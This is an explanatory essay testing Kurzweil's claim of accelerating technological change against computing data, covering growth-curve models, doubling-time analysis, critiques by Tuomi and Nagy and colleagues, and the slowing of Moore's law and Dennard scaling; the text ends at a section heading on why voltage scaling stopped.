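# Does computing progress since 2000 show that technological change accelerates without limit?

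## The claim and how it can be tested

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, named it the law of accelerating returns and offered computing as his main evidence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy had grown at least exponentially throughout, across five kinds of hardware. He used this and similar trends to forecast a "Singularity", a period of change so fast that people with today's minds could not keep up. His forecast can now be tested against more than two decades of later data on chips, prices and productivity.

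### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject use the same words for three different claims. The weakest is steady exponential growth, in which a technology improves by the same percentage every year, so its performance takes as long to double in 2020 as it did in 1990. A stronger claim is acceleration, in which the percentage itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. The strongest is acceleration without limit, in which the growth rate eventually exceeds any given level and, in the most extreme version, becomes infinite on a particular date.

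People confuse these kinds of growth because the yearly gain gets bigger under all of them. If computers double in speed every two years, each doubling adds as much speed as all the progress before it, which feels like acceleration even though the percentage growth rate is constant. Kurzweil's 2001 essay adds to the confusion by counting ordinary exponential growth, "a regular Moore's Law", as accelerating returns. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The essay also argues that growth has been "double" exponential, with the growth rate itself growing exponentially. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a milder version of his law, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. A constant doubling time would fit this version but contradict the double-exponential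 claim.

The idea of runaway progress is older than Kurzweil's forecast. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence, once it drove progress, would create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. Like Kurzweil, Vinge thought technological progress was already accelerating, but he and Good both expected the runaway to begin only once something more intelligent than a human existed. Kurzweil bases his forecast on the acceleration itself, which he traces through technology and back into biological evolution.

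That difference determines what the record since 2000 can show. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, pointed out that historical growth data can probably neither support nor undermine an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, which starts only when the ultraintelligent machine exists. If chips improved at a constant percentage rate from 2000 to 2020, that would be evidence against Kurzweil's claim but not against Good's. Vinge's claim can be partly tested, because he described in advance what might happen if no singularity was coming. He wrote that hardware performance curves might begin to level off in the early 2000s, as engineers failed to automate enough of the design work.

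Hardly anyone has defended a literally infinite rate of progress. Sandberg lists it as one of nine meanings of "technological singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He gives one possible exception, Frank Tipler's theory about the end of a collapsing universe. Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and he expected physical limits to become an issue within a couple of centuries. In his 2024 book, he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and writes that his prediction "does not suggest that rates of change will actually become infinite".

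*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text on a University of Southern California website, still explains Kurzweil's term "singularity" using a mathematical function that goes to infinity, and identifies that function as the rate of progress. The claim that progress becomes infinite would be easy to refute, but refuting it would not disprove anything Kurzweil actually claimed.

### Four growth curves

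Each of the three claims corresponds to a curve, and a fourth curve describes growth that eventually stops. The curves are easiest to compare on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor (for example, from 10 to 100 to 1,000), so the slope of the line shows the percentage growth rate.

Exponential growth follows the formula x = x₀ × 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value, t the number of years elapsed and T the doubling time. T is constant, so exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

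In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially: x = x₀ × 2^(a × (2^(t/b) − 1)), where b is the number of years the growth rate takes to double and a is the number of times x doubles in the first b years. The curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical.

Hyperbolic growth follows x = x₀ × D/(D − t). As t approaches a specific date, D, the denominator approaches zero and x goes to infinity, so the line on the chart bends upward and becomes vertical at D.

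An S-curve levels off near a ceiling K. Its usual formula is x = K/(1 + c × 2^(−t/T)), where c sets how far below the ceiling growth begins and T is the doubling time while x is far below K. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is nearly straight at first if it starts far below the ceiling, then flattens.

These values come from the simplest version of each formula:

| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
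|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(t/10) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | 40/(40 − t) | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite |
| S-curve, ceiling 9 | 9/(1 + 8 × 2^(−t/10)) | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The hyperbola is heading for infinity, yet it has the lowest value of the four rows in years 10, 20 and 30. A quantity's size shows very little about whether its growth is accelerating, but its doubling times do show this. The hyperbola doubles after 20 years, then after 10 more, then 5, then 2.5. Because 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 40, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. The double exponential's doubling times also shrink, averaging 10 years in the first decade, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. But this average halves only once per decade, however many doublings the decade contains, so any finite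 period contains a finite number of doublings.

A small change in a model's assumptions can determine whether growth stays finite or reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg, working from models by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows that growth is double exponential if its rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the current level, but reaches infinity at a finite date if the rate rises with the square of that logarithm. Another model in his survey, by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, assumes that AI systems join the research community and that the doubling time of computing per dollar shortens as the community grows. Starting from a four-year doubling time, the model reaches infinity in roughly 5 to 22 years, depending on how much money goes into AI.

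Kurzweil discussed Moravec's models with Moravec and Vinge and was unconvinced by the ones in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil thought data might justify a double exponential, but tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. Sandberg is less troubled by such models. He argues that a formula that becomes infinite at some date can still describe the years before it well, much as theories of gravity contain singularities but still work away from them.

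An S-curve can also be mistaken for acceleration because its first half bends upward on an ordinary chart, but its percentage growth falls from the start. In the table it gains 80% in the first decade, then 67%, 50% and 33% in the next three. Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. He claims that when one paradigm, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits, approaches its limit, another takes over and overall growth continues. A levelling-off in one technology would therefore refute him only if no other technology continued the growth.

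### The doubling-time test

The test for acceleration is to split the record into successive periods, compute the growth rate in each, and see whether the doubling time shrinks. For any period,

doubling time = length of the period × log 2 / log(final value / initial value).

A shrinking doubling time means acceleration, a constant one means steady exponential growth, and a lengthening one means that growth is slowing, even if the totals are large.

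Suppose a hypothetical computer part scores 100 on some measure of speed in 2000 and its score doubles every two years. By 2020 it scores 102,400, having gained 100 points in the first two years and 51,200 in the last two. The doubling time was two years throughout, so its percentage growth rate did not increase. On an ordinary chart, however, the line looks nearly flat for most of the period and then rises steeply, which could be misread as a sudden surge in progress.

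Now compare it with two other invented parts that start and finish at the same values:

| Part | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | Doubling time 2000–2010 | Doubling time 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 3,200 | 102,400 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Accelerating | 100 | 800 | 102,400 | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Slowing | 100 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |

A thousandfold improvement in twenty years is not enough to show which row the part belongs to, because only the middle column distinguishes the rows.

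Kurzweil used this kind of evidence himself, reporting in 2001 that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. If those figures are right, they show acceleration. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. It also describes the long-run trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which indicates steady exponential growth. The 2001 and 2024 figures may rest on different machines and methods, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but taken at face value they show no further shortening of the doubling time.

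The same book says that the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no such part, because where it seems to steepen depends on the range plotted. On ordinary axes, a curve plotted from 1950 to 2000 seems to take off in the 1990s. If the same curve is extended to 2050 and the axis is rescaled, the apparent take-off moves to the 2040s. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no take-off.

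### Transistors, chips and FLOP/s

Most evidence about computing uses a few technical units. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, wired together to store and process data. Transistor counts measure how many of these switches a manufacturer can fit on a chip, but not how much useful work the chip does.

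Engineers often measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers. The number format is how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number, such as 32, 16 or 8. Using fewer bits lowers precision but lets the same silicon do more operations per second. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the number format is also given.

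Price-performance is the speed a dollar buys, after adjusting for inflation. Suppose one chip costs $1,000 and performs 10 trillion FLOP/s, and its successor costs $2,000 and performs 40 trillion. Speed has quadrupled, but price-performance has only doubled, from 10 billion to 20 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the maker quoted the old chip's speed for 32-bit arithmetic and the new chip's for 16-bit, part of that doubling comes from the lower precision.

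### How the verdict can change

The choice of measure affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Kurzweil preferred speed per unit of cost to transistor counts because it captures improvements in design as well as smaller components. One such improvement is pipelining, where a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. His argument is fair, but the broader measure also reflects changes in price and number format, which a transistor count would leave out. Measures further from the hardware can diverge even more. In a reader comment at Econlib (2005), Barkley Rosser noted that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had changed only slightly from one decade to the next. He gave no figures, but explained that if each unit of research yields less than it used to, more inventions need not mean faster economic progress.

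The choice of start year can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. A hypothetical chip maker releases new models in 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016, each four times as fast as the last, so the underlying trend is a steady doubling every two years. Comparing 2003–2009 with 2009–2015 gives a doubling time that lengthens from 1.5 years to 3, because the first period includes two launches and the second includes one. Comparing 2005–2011 with 2011–2017 gives one that shortens from 3 years to 1.5, and both calculations are correct. Real products also improve in jumps, so a conclusion that depends on one particular start year is weak evidence.

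Short windows of data can hide acceleration. A growth rate that doubles every decade rises by only about 15% in two years, and ordinary noise in prices and speed tests can obscure a change that small. Kurzweil makes a related complaint about public opinion, telling a Long Now Foundation audience in 2005 that people mistake short sections of an exponential for straight lines. Long windows can also mislead, because a curve can fit the past for a very long time and then stop fitting. Sandberg reports that several researchers found world population a good match for a hyperbola heading to infinity, but population has not followed that curve since 1970.

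Historical turning points are even riskier data, because someone has to decide what counts as one, and recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins derived an equation for fundamental shifts in human thinking, which he called "mindsteps". The equation converges on the year 2053, but Sandberg notes that it rests on only five data points. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

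## Kurzweil's model and the evidence up to about 2005

In Kurzweil's charts, doubling times appeared to shorten through the twentieth century. He gave a short algebraic model to explain this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the model's main version, the acceleration comes from people spending more and more on computing, not from computers helping to design better computers.

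### The derivation

Kurzweil starts with two quantities that change over time. V is the "velocity" of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because people use computers to work out how to build better ones:

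dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the knowledge added per year, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like a bank balance at a fixed interest rate. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where e is about 2.718, and the doubling time is constant at 0.69/(c₁c₂) years. So the feedback from computers to computer design produces exponential growth without accelerating the growth rate.

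To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds a third quantity, N, for the resources people devote to computing. He assumes that N grows exponentially and that knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

The percentage growth rate of W in this version is c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to N. Suppose computing power initially doubles every four years and N doubles every ten. After ten years computing power doubles every two years, and after twenty it doubles every year. If spending (N) stops growing at year ten, the doubling time stays at two years, because the second exponential comes entirely from growth in N.

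Kurzweil bases the growth of N on economic growth rather than deriving it. He says the economy has grown exponentially for at least a century and "snaps back" after recessions. He thinks better technology drives economic growth, but N doesn't depend on V or W in any of his equations.

The model also assumes no diminishing returns, so doubling either knowledge (W) or money (N) always doubles the pace of discovery. If doubling N raised the pace by only 20%, growth would still be double exponential, with a slower second exponential. The assumption about knowledge matters more, because growth is double exponential only if the pace of discovery rises with W to the power of exactly 1. If it rose with W^0.9, growth would eventually become an ordinary exponential, at ten times the growth rate of N. With an exponent above 1, W would reach infinity at a finite date, as Kurzweil's appendix shows.

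Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because, he argues, innovations multiply one another's effects. A better type of circuit, better wiring and a better algorithm each raise speed by some factor, regardless of the other two. But if every unit of knowledge multiplied the pace of discovery, growth would follow dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects such solutions, as he did the versions of Moravec's models that reach infinity. His argument concerns how much an innovation is worth once found, and leaves open the empirical question of whether the next one takes more work to find.

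Kurzweil also derives the same curve without N. He argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n × log n, and he adds a similar term for knowledge: dW/dt = W + W ln W. The percentage growth rate then rises with the logarithm of W, as in one of Moravec's models, and the result is again a double exponential. The support for the extra term is thin, since Kurzweil argues by analogy with the internet and seems to have picked the term because it gives the curve he already saw in his data.

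### The fitted formula

For the data themselves, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 100,000 seconds. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

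The doubling time follows from the slope. The exponent rises by 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) per year, since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4 and 6 × ln(3.4)/100 is 0.0734. Doubling S adds log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, to the exponent, so

doubling time = 0.301/(0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)) = 4.1/3.4^((year − 1900)/100) years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
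| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

The curve agrees fairly well with the doubling times Kurzweil reported in 2001. Its doubling time averages 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966, compared with his figures of three and two years.

His best-known hardware forecasts come from this formula. He estimated that simulating what every region of the human brain does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is his figure for ten billion brains. He also gave a higher estimate of 10¹⁹, for a simulation that captures the behaviour of every neuron and connection. That thousandfold difference moves the first date by less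 than nine years, to about 2031. Because the curve is so steep, even a large error in the brain estimate changes the dates little, so they depend mainly on whether computing keeps following the curve.

The formula fits badly with the model meant to explain it. In the formula, the percentage growth rate rises by only about 1.2% a year, doubling in 57 years. In the model, that rate is proportional to spending on computing, N, so spending should also have grown by 1.2% a year. But Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, it would have been more than $270 billion in 1900, decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, and if the model were right, computing would have accelerated far more than his data show. Strongly diminishing returns to spending would explain the discrepancy, but the model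 leaves them out.

### Tuomi's objection

Some critics doubted the data as well as the theory. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that computing had never followed a regular exponential trend. He complained that people had stretched Moore's law from the number of components on a chip to the chip's processing power, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, without checking whether the doubling still held at each step. Many of them quoted a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore denied giving that figure, telling an interviewer, "I said one year, and then two years."

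Tuomi examined Intel's list of its microprocessors. In the first decade after 1971, the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months. After Intel introduced its 80386 family, doubling took closer to 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it took about 54. By the doubling-time test, that is a marked slowdown. Counts then jumped, largely because Intel moved extra fast memory from separate chips onto the processor chip. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, compared with 2,250 on the first chip in 1971. That averages about one doubling every two years, which nearly matches Moore's revised rate, but growth did not follow that rate in the years between.

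A chart-maker can also smooth a trend by choosing which date to give each product. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit memory chip, which could be dated to 1976, when customers could first buy one, or perhaps to 1983, when manufacturers shipped the most.

Tuomi's price evidence is more awkward for his argument. He cites estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell by about 18% a year in 1976–1989, 34% in 1989–1994 and 41% in 1994–1999. Tuomi mistakenly converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, which are the doubling times for a quantity that rises by 18%, 34% or 41% a year. Prices falling at those rates halve in about 42, 20 and 16 months. The halving time shrinks in both sets of figures, so these prices depart from a steady exponential in the direction Kurzweil claimed.

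Other prices in the same paper show the opposite trend. An index for memory chips fell by about 41% a year in the late 1970s but only 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. The economist Ariel Pakes estimated that quality-adjusted PC prices fell by about 17% a year in 1995–2000, which means they took nearly four years to halve. Berndt's figures for the same period give a halving time of 16 months, almost three times as fast. Both measures also differ somewhat from Kurzweil's, because a quality-adjusted price depends on what buyers pay for extra speed, memory and other features, and buyers may not value a computer ten times as fast at ten times as much.

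Tuomi also argued that the chip industry had not grown exponentially in the strict sense, in which growth depends only on the present state of the thing growing. The industry had run into trouble several times, and each time new demand from outside had rescued it, first from calculators and digital clocks, then from larger computers, then from the IBM PC, and then from the internet. If he is right, a forecaster cannot assume that N will grow exponentially, because its growth depended on a series of inventions that nobody could have scheduled.

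Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were correct, two computers he had used "never really existed". One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other ran a billion per second and had recently cost him $2,000. He added that Tuomi was trying to "prove that the world of information technology is flat (i.e., linear)".

Tuomi had not claimed that. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber attribute the disagreement to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly, for doubling at a fixed rate, and Kurzweil used very loosely. That seems right, though in 2001 Kurzweil had defined exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time, which is Tuomi's meaning. Kurzweil's two computers show that the total gain was enormous, which Tuomi never disputed,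 but they can't show how the doubling time changed. The average rate they imply isn't especially fast, either. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) counted 24 doublings in instructions per second per dollar since he arrived at MIT. That averages one doubling every 1.6 years from 1967 to 2006, but he said in the same talk that price-performance was doubling every year.

Tuomi's definition of exponential growth excludes double exponentials. So he and Kurzweil agreed, apparently without noticing, that computing had not doubled at a fixed rate, but they disagreed about whether the departures from that rate formed a pattern.

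### A statistical test

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues looked for superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. They used a database of six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. Three series measure how much information a device can store, transmit or process, and the other three measure how much of each a dollar buys after inflation. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The processing series run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the storage series start with punched cards. In each series they kept only the machines that beat everything before them, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would matter less.

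Koh and Magee had drawn a straight line through each series on a logarithmic scale. Nagy and colleagues replaced the line with a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set its level and slope, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. The doubling time changes by 0.69λ years per year, so it lengthens if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. With λ = −0.1, for example, it would fall by about 0.7 years per decade. A negative λ therefore means hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time would eventually reach zero and performance would become infinite.

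Nagy and colleagues also changed how the model handles errors. Records above the trend tend to have neighbours above it too, but a simple regression treats each one as independent evidence. They allowed the errors of nearby years to be correlated, with the correlation weakening as the years get further apart.

In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, which means that growth was faster than exponential. This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's claim about the twentieth century, and it doesn't depend on his choice of machines.

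It is much weaker as evidence about *how* growth accelerated. The hyperbola implies a date at which each technology becomes infinitely good, but the margins of error were too wide for those dates to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues then tried a double exponential, the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's formula, and a piecewise exponential, which grows at one constant rate up to some year, estimated from the data, and at a different constant rate afterwards.

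They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three with any confidence. The curves are almost identical over the years with data and separate only when extended into the future.

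The economist William Nordhaus favoured a single break. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which Nagy and colleagues quote, he concluded from his own measures of processing speed that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II". That would mean slow growth with mechanical calculators and fast growth with electronic computers, with nothing to suggest that the fast rate must keep rising. Nagy and colleagues expected a curve with two trends to predict badly, because it gives no reason why a third shouldn't follow, and they did not treat their own break years as technological revolutions.

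The choice matters a great deal for forecasts. Kurzweil's curve rises about two-billion-fold between 1950 and 2000, an average of one doubling every 1.6 years. Someone who believed in a single wartime break could join those two points with a straight line on a logarithmic chart and extend it. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's rate for 2000 but expected no further acceleration would extend the curve at 1.2 years per doubling:

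| Growth after 2000 | One human brain (10¹⁶) for $1,000 | Ten billion brains (10²⁶) for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 |
| Constant doubling time of 1.2 years | 2026 | 2066 |
| Constant doubling time of 1.6 years | 2035 | 2089 |

All three rows start from the same value in 2000. The first two dates in the middle column are only three years apart, so even a prediction that came true exactly in 2023 would have been weak evidence that the growth rate was still rising. By mid-century, the dates are decades apart.

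Acceleration in the data wouldn't confirm Kurzweil's explanation. Nagy and colleagues sketch a different mechanism, which doesn't require computers to help design their successors. Each record-breaking innovation has to wait until the last of many independent requirements is in place. Depending on how those waiting times vary, performance can grow faster than exponentially, exponentially or more slowly.

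All of these curves describe the data used to fit them, and Nagy and colleagues warn that such fits are unreliable for prediction. Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended Koh and Magee's figures for instructions per second per dollar, using data from hardware websites, and saw a continuing exponential trend. They did not test whether the growth rate had changed. If it stayed constant, that would favour a past break in the trend over a growth rate that keeps rising.

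## Transistors and processor speed since 2000

Data on chips since 2000 can help show whether computing growth has kept accelerating. For decades, each new generation of chips had more transistors than the last, and those transistors were also cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. After the early 2000s, these improvements no longer all happened together, so each needs to be assessed separately.

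### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of its silicon and packaging over more of them, but also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and reported that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

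The number of components on the most complex chips rose about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975, doubling about once a year. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, much of it from filling space that earlier chips had used for wiring and insulation. But designers had by then used up most of that space, and Moore thought they could gain at most another factor of four this way.

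Without the clever design, the other two factors give about nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and people now call this version Moore's law. Given the law's actual performance, Mollick (2006) found it curious that people in the industry praised it as "the only stable ruler" companies could rely on.

### Transistor density

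The two-year pace of Moore's law didn't last. Intel was still close to it in 2000, when the Pentium 4 came out, but by 2018 its processors had about one-fifteenth of the transistors the law predicted. Doubling every two years would have multiplied the count by 512 over those 18 years. If the whole gap opened after 2000, the count grew by a factor of about 34, doubling about every three and a half years.

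Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, also put the current doubling time at more than three years, based on transistors per unit of area. He argued that counts per chip can overstate the trend, because makers have gradually enlarged their chips and now sell several pieces of silicon in one package as a single "chip".

Zhang also proposed a replacement for Moore's law, in which the logarithm of density rises with t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This formula predicts a slowdown, but a smaller one than has occurred. If the doubling time was two years in 1975, the formula would put it at only about 2.3 years by 2022, while Zhang himself reports more than three.

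Part of the reason is that new manufacturing processes, known as process generations or nodes, arrive less often. In Stanford University's *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, slides for a talk in January 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy noted that the time between nodes is increasing and that the industry gave up its shared technology roadmap about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard. Intel shipped its first 14-nanometre chips in 2014 but did not ship 10-nanometre chips in large numbers until 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025.

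Each new manufacturing process also brings a smaller gain in transistor density. Under Moore's law, density doubles with every two-year generation, but TSMC advertised a gain of only about 15% for a typical chip when it moved from its enhanced 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre process.

The names of the generations hide this, because they look like measurements. They once referred to the size of features on the chip, but by the early 2000s they no longer matched any real length. Makers still choose each name to be roughly 0.7 times the last, since multiplying every length by 0.7 roughly halves the area. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) gives lengths for the gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off, of 50 to 70 nanometres in the 90-nanometre generation and 35 nanometres in a 65-nanometre process.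 More recently, the names have become smaller than the real dimensions. In the 2-nanometre class, neighbouring gates are still more than 40 nanometres apart. No maker claims that a 2-nanometre chip holds anything close to 200 times as many transistors per unit of area as a 28-nanometre one, though the names, taken literally, would imply almost that many.

Density has kept growing since 2000, then, but at a falling percentage rate.

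### Cost per transistor and on-chip memory

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The cost condition has been harder to meet than the doubling. A chipmaker prints chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer, so the cost of a transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process makes the wafer 60% more expensive but doubles the number of working transistors, each one costs 20% less. If the number rises by only 60%, the cost per transistor stays the same.

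People in the industry disagree about whether the cost per transistor has stopped falling. After the 28-nanometre generation of about 2011, chipmakers had to print the finest patterns in several passes and build transistors with a more complicated three-dimensional shape, and both changes raised the cost of a wafer. Some analysts concluded that later generations brought little or no saving per transistor. Intel maintained that its own cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nanometres, because the number of transistors it fitted on a wafer was rising faster than the wafer's cost.

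Intel and the analysts could both be right, since Intel was describing its own factories and the analysts were mostly estimating what contract manufacturers' customers paid. Chipmakers don't publish enough about their wafer costs for an outsider to settle the question. In a set of slides, Hennessy (2020) took a middle position, showing the decline in cost per transistor as slowing and warning designers that even unused transistors now cost money. A slowdown seems well supported, but a complete stop at 28 nanometres is less certain, and nobody in the dispute claims that the decline has sped up.

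On-chip memory has done worse than the logic circuits that do the calculating. A processor keeps the data it is using in static memory, or SRAM, because fetching it from a separate chip takes much longer. Each SRAM cell holds one bit by balancing several transistors against each other, so it can fail if random variations make them too different. Dennard and colleagues warned in 2006 that such variations already made SRAM unacceptably unstable at low voltages, and that further shrinking would make this worse.

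The SRAM cell in TSMC's enhanced 3-nanometre process is no smaller than the one in its 5-nanometre process, although the logic shrank considerably. The 2-nanometre process then made the cell somewhat smaller. Hennessy's 2026 slides describe SRAM as "falling behind logic". A chip with a lot of memory therefore gains less density from a new generation than the headline figure its maker gives.

Flash memory was still growing quickly after hard disks had slowed. *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, a set of Florida State University course slides from about 2019, puts the growth of flash memory at 50–60% a year per chip, while hard disk growth had fallen from about 40% a year to less than 5%.

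### Dennard scaling

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt unless each one gave off less heat. In 1965 Moore saw that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out the rules for achieving this.

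If engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by k, the chip can run k times as fast. The gate's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so capacitance falls by a factor of k. The charge needed to switch the transistor is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by a factor of k². The current that delivers this charge falls by a factor of k, so switching takes 1/k as long.

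When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance also falls by a factor of k. The energy of each switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of k³. Power is this energy times the number of operations per second. Since the transistor switches k times as often, its power falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area does not change.

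The final column below shows what happens if the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, assuming that the transistors still get k times faster:

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Switching speed | k | k |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

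Each process generation traditionally shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4. With voltage scaling, that gave twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for no extra heat. According to Zhang, designers gained roughly another 40% by using the extra transistors to improve the processor's design, so performance nearly doubled with each generation. Without voltage scaling, the heat per unit of area would double each time.

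Chipmakers had never followed the rule exactly. From IBM's records and their own knowledge of the industry, Dennard and colleagues found that voltage had fallen only with the square root of gate length. At that rate, power per unit of area rises about 40% a generation, so the industry was using up its margin for cooling even while scaling seemed to work.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

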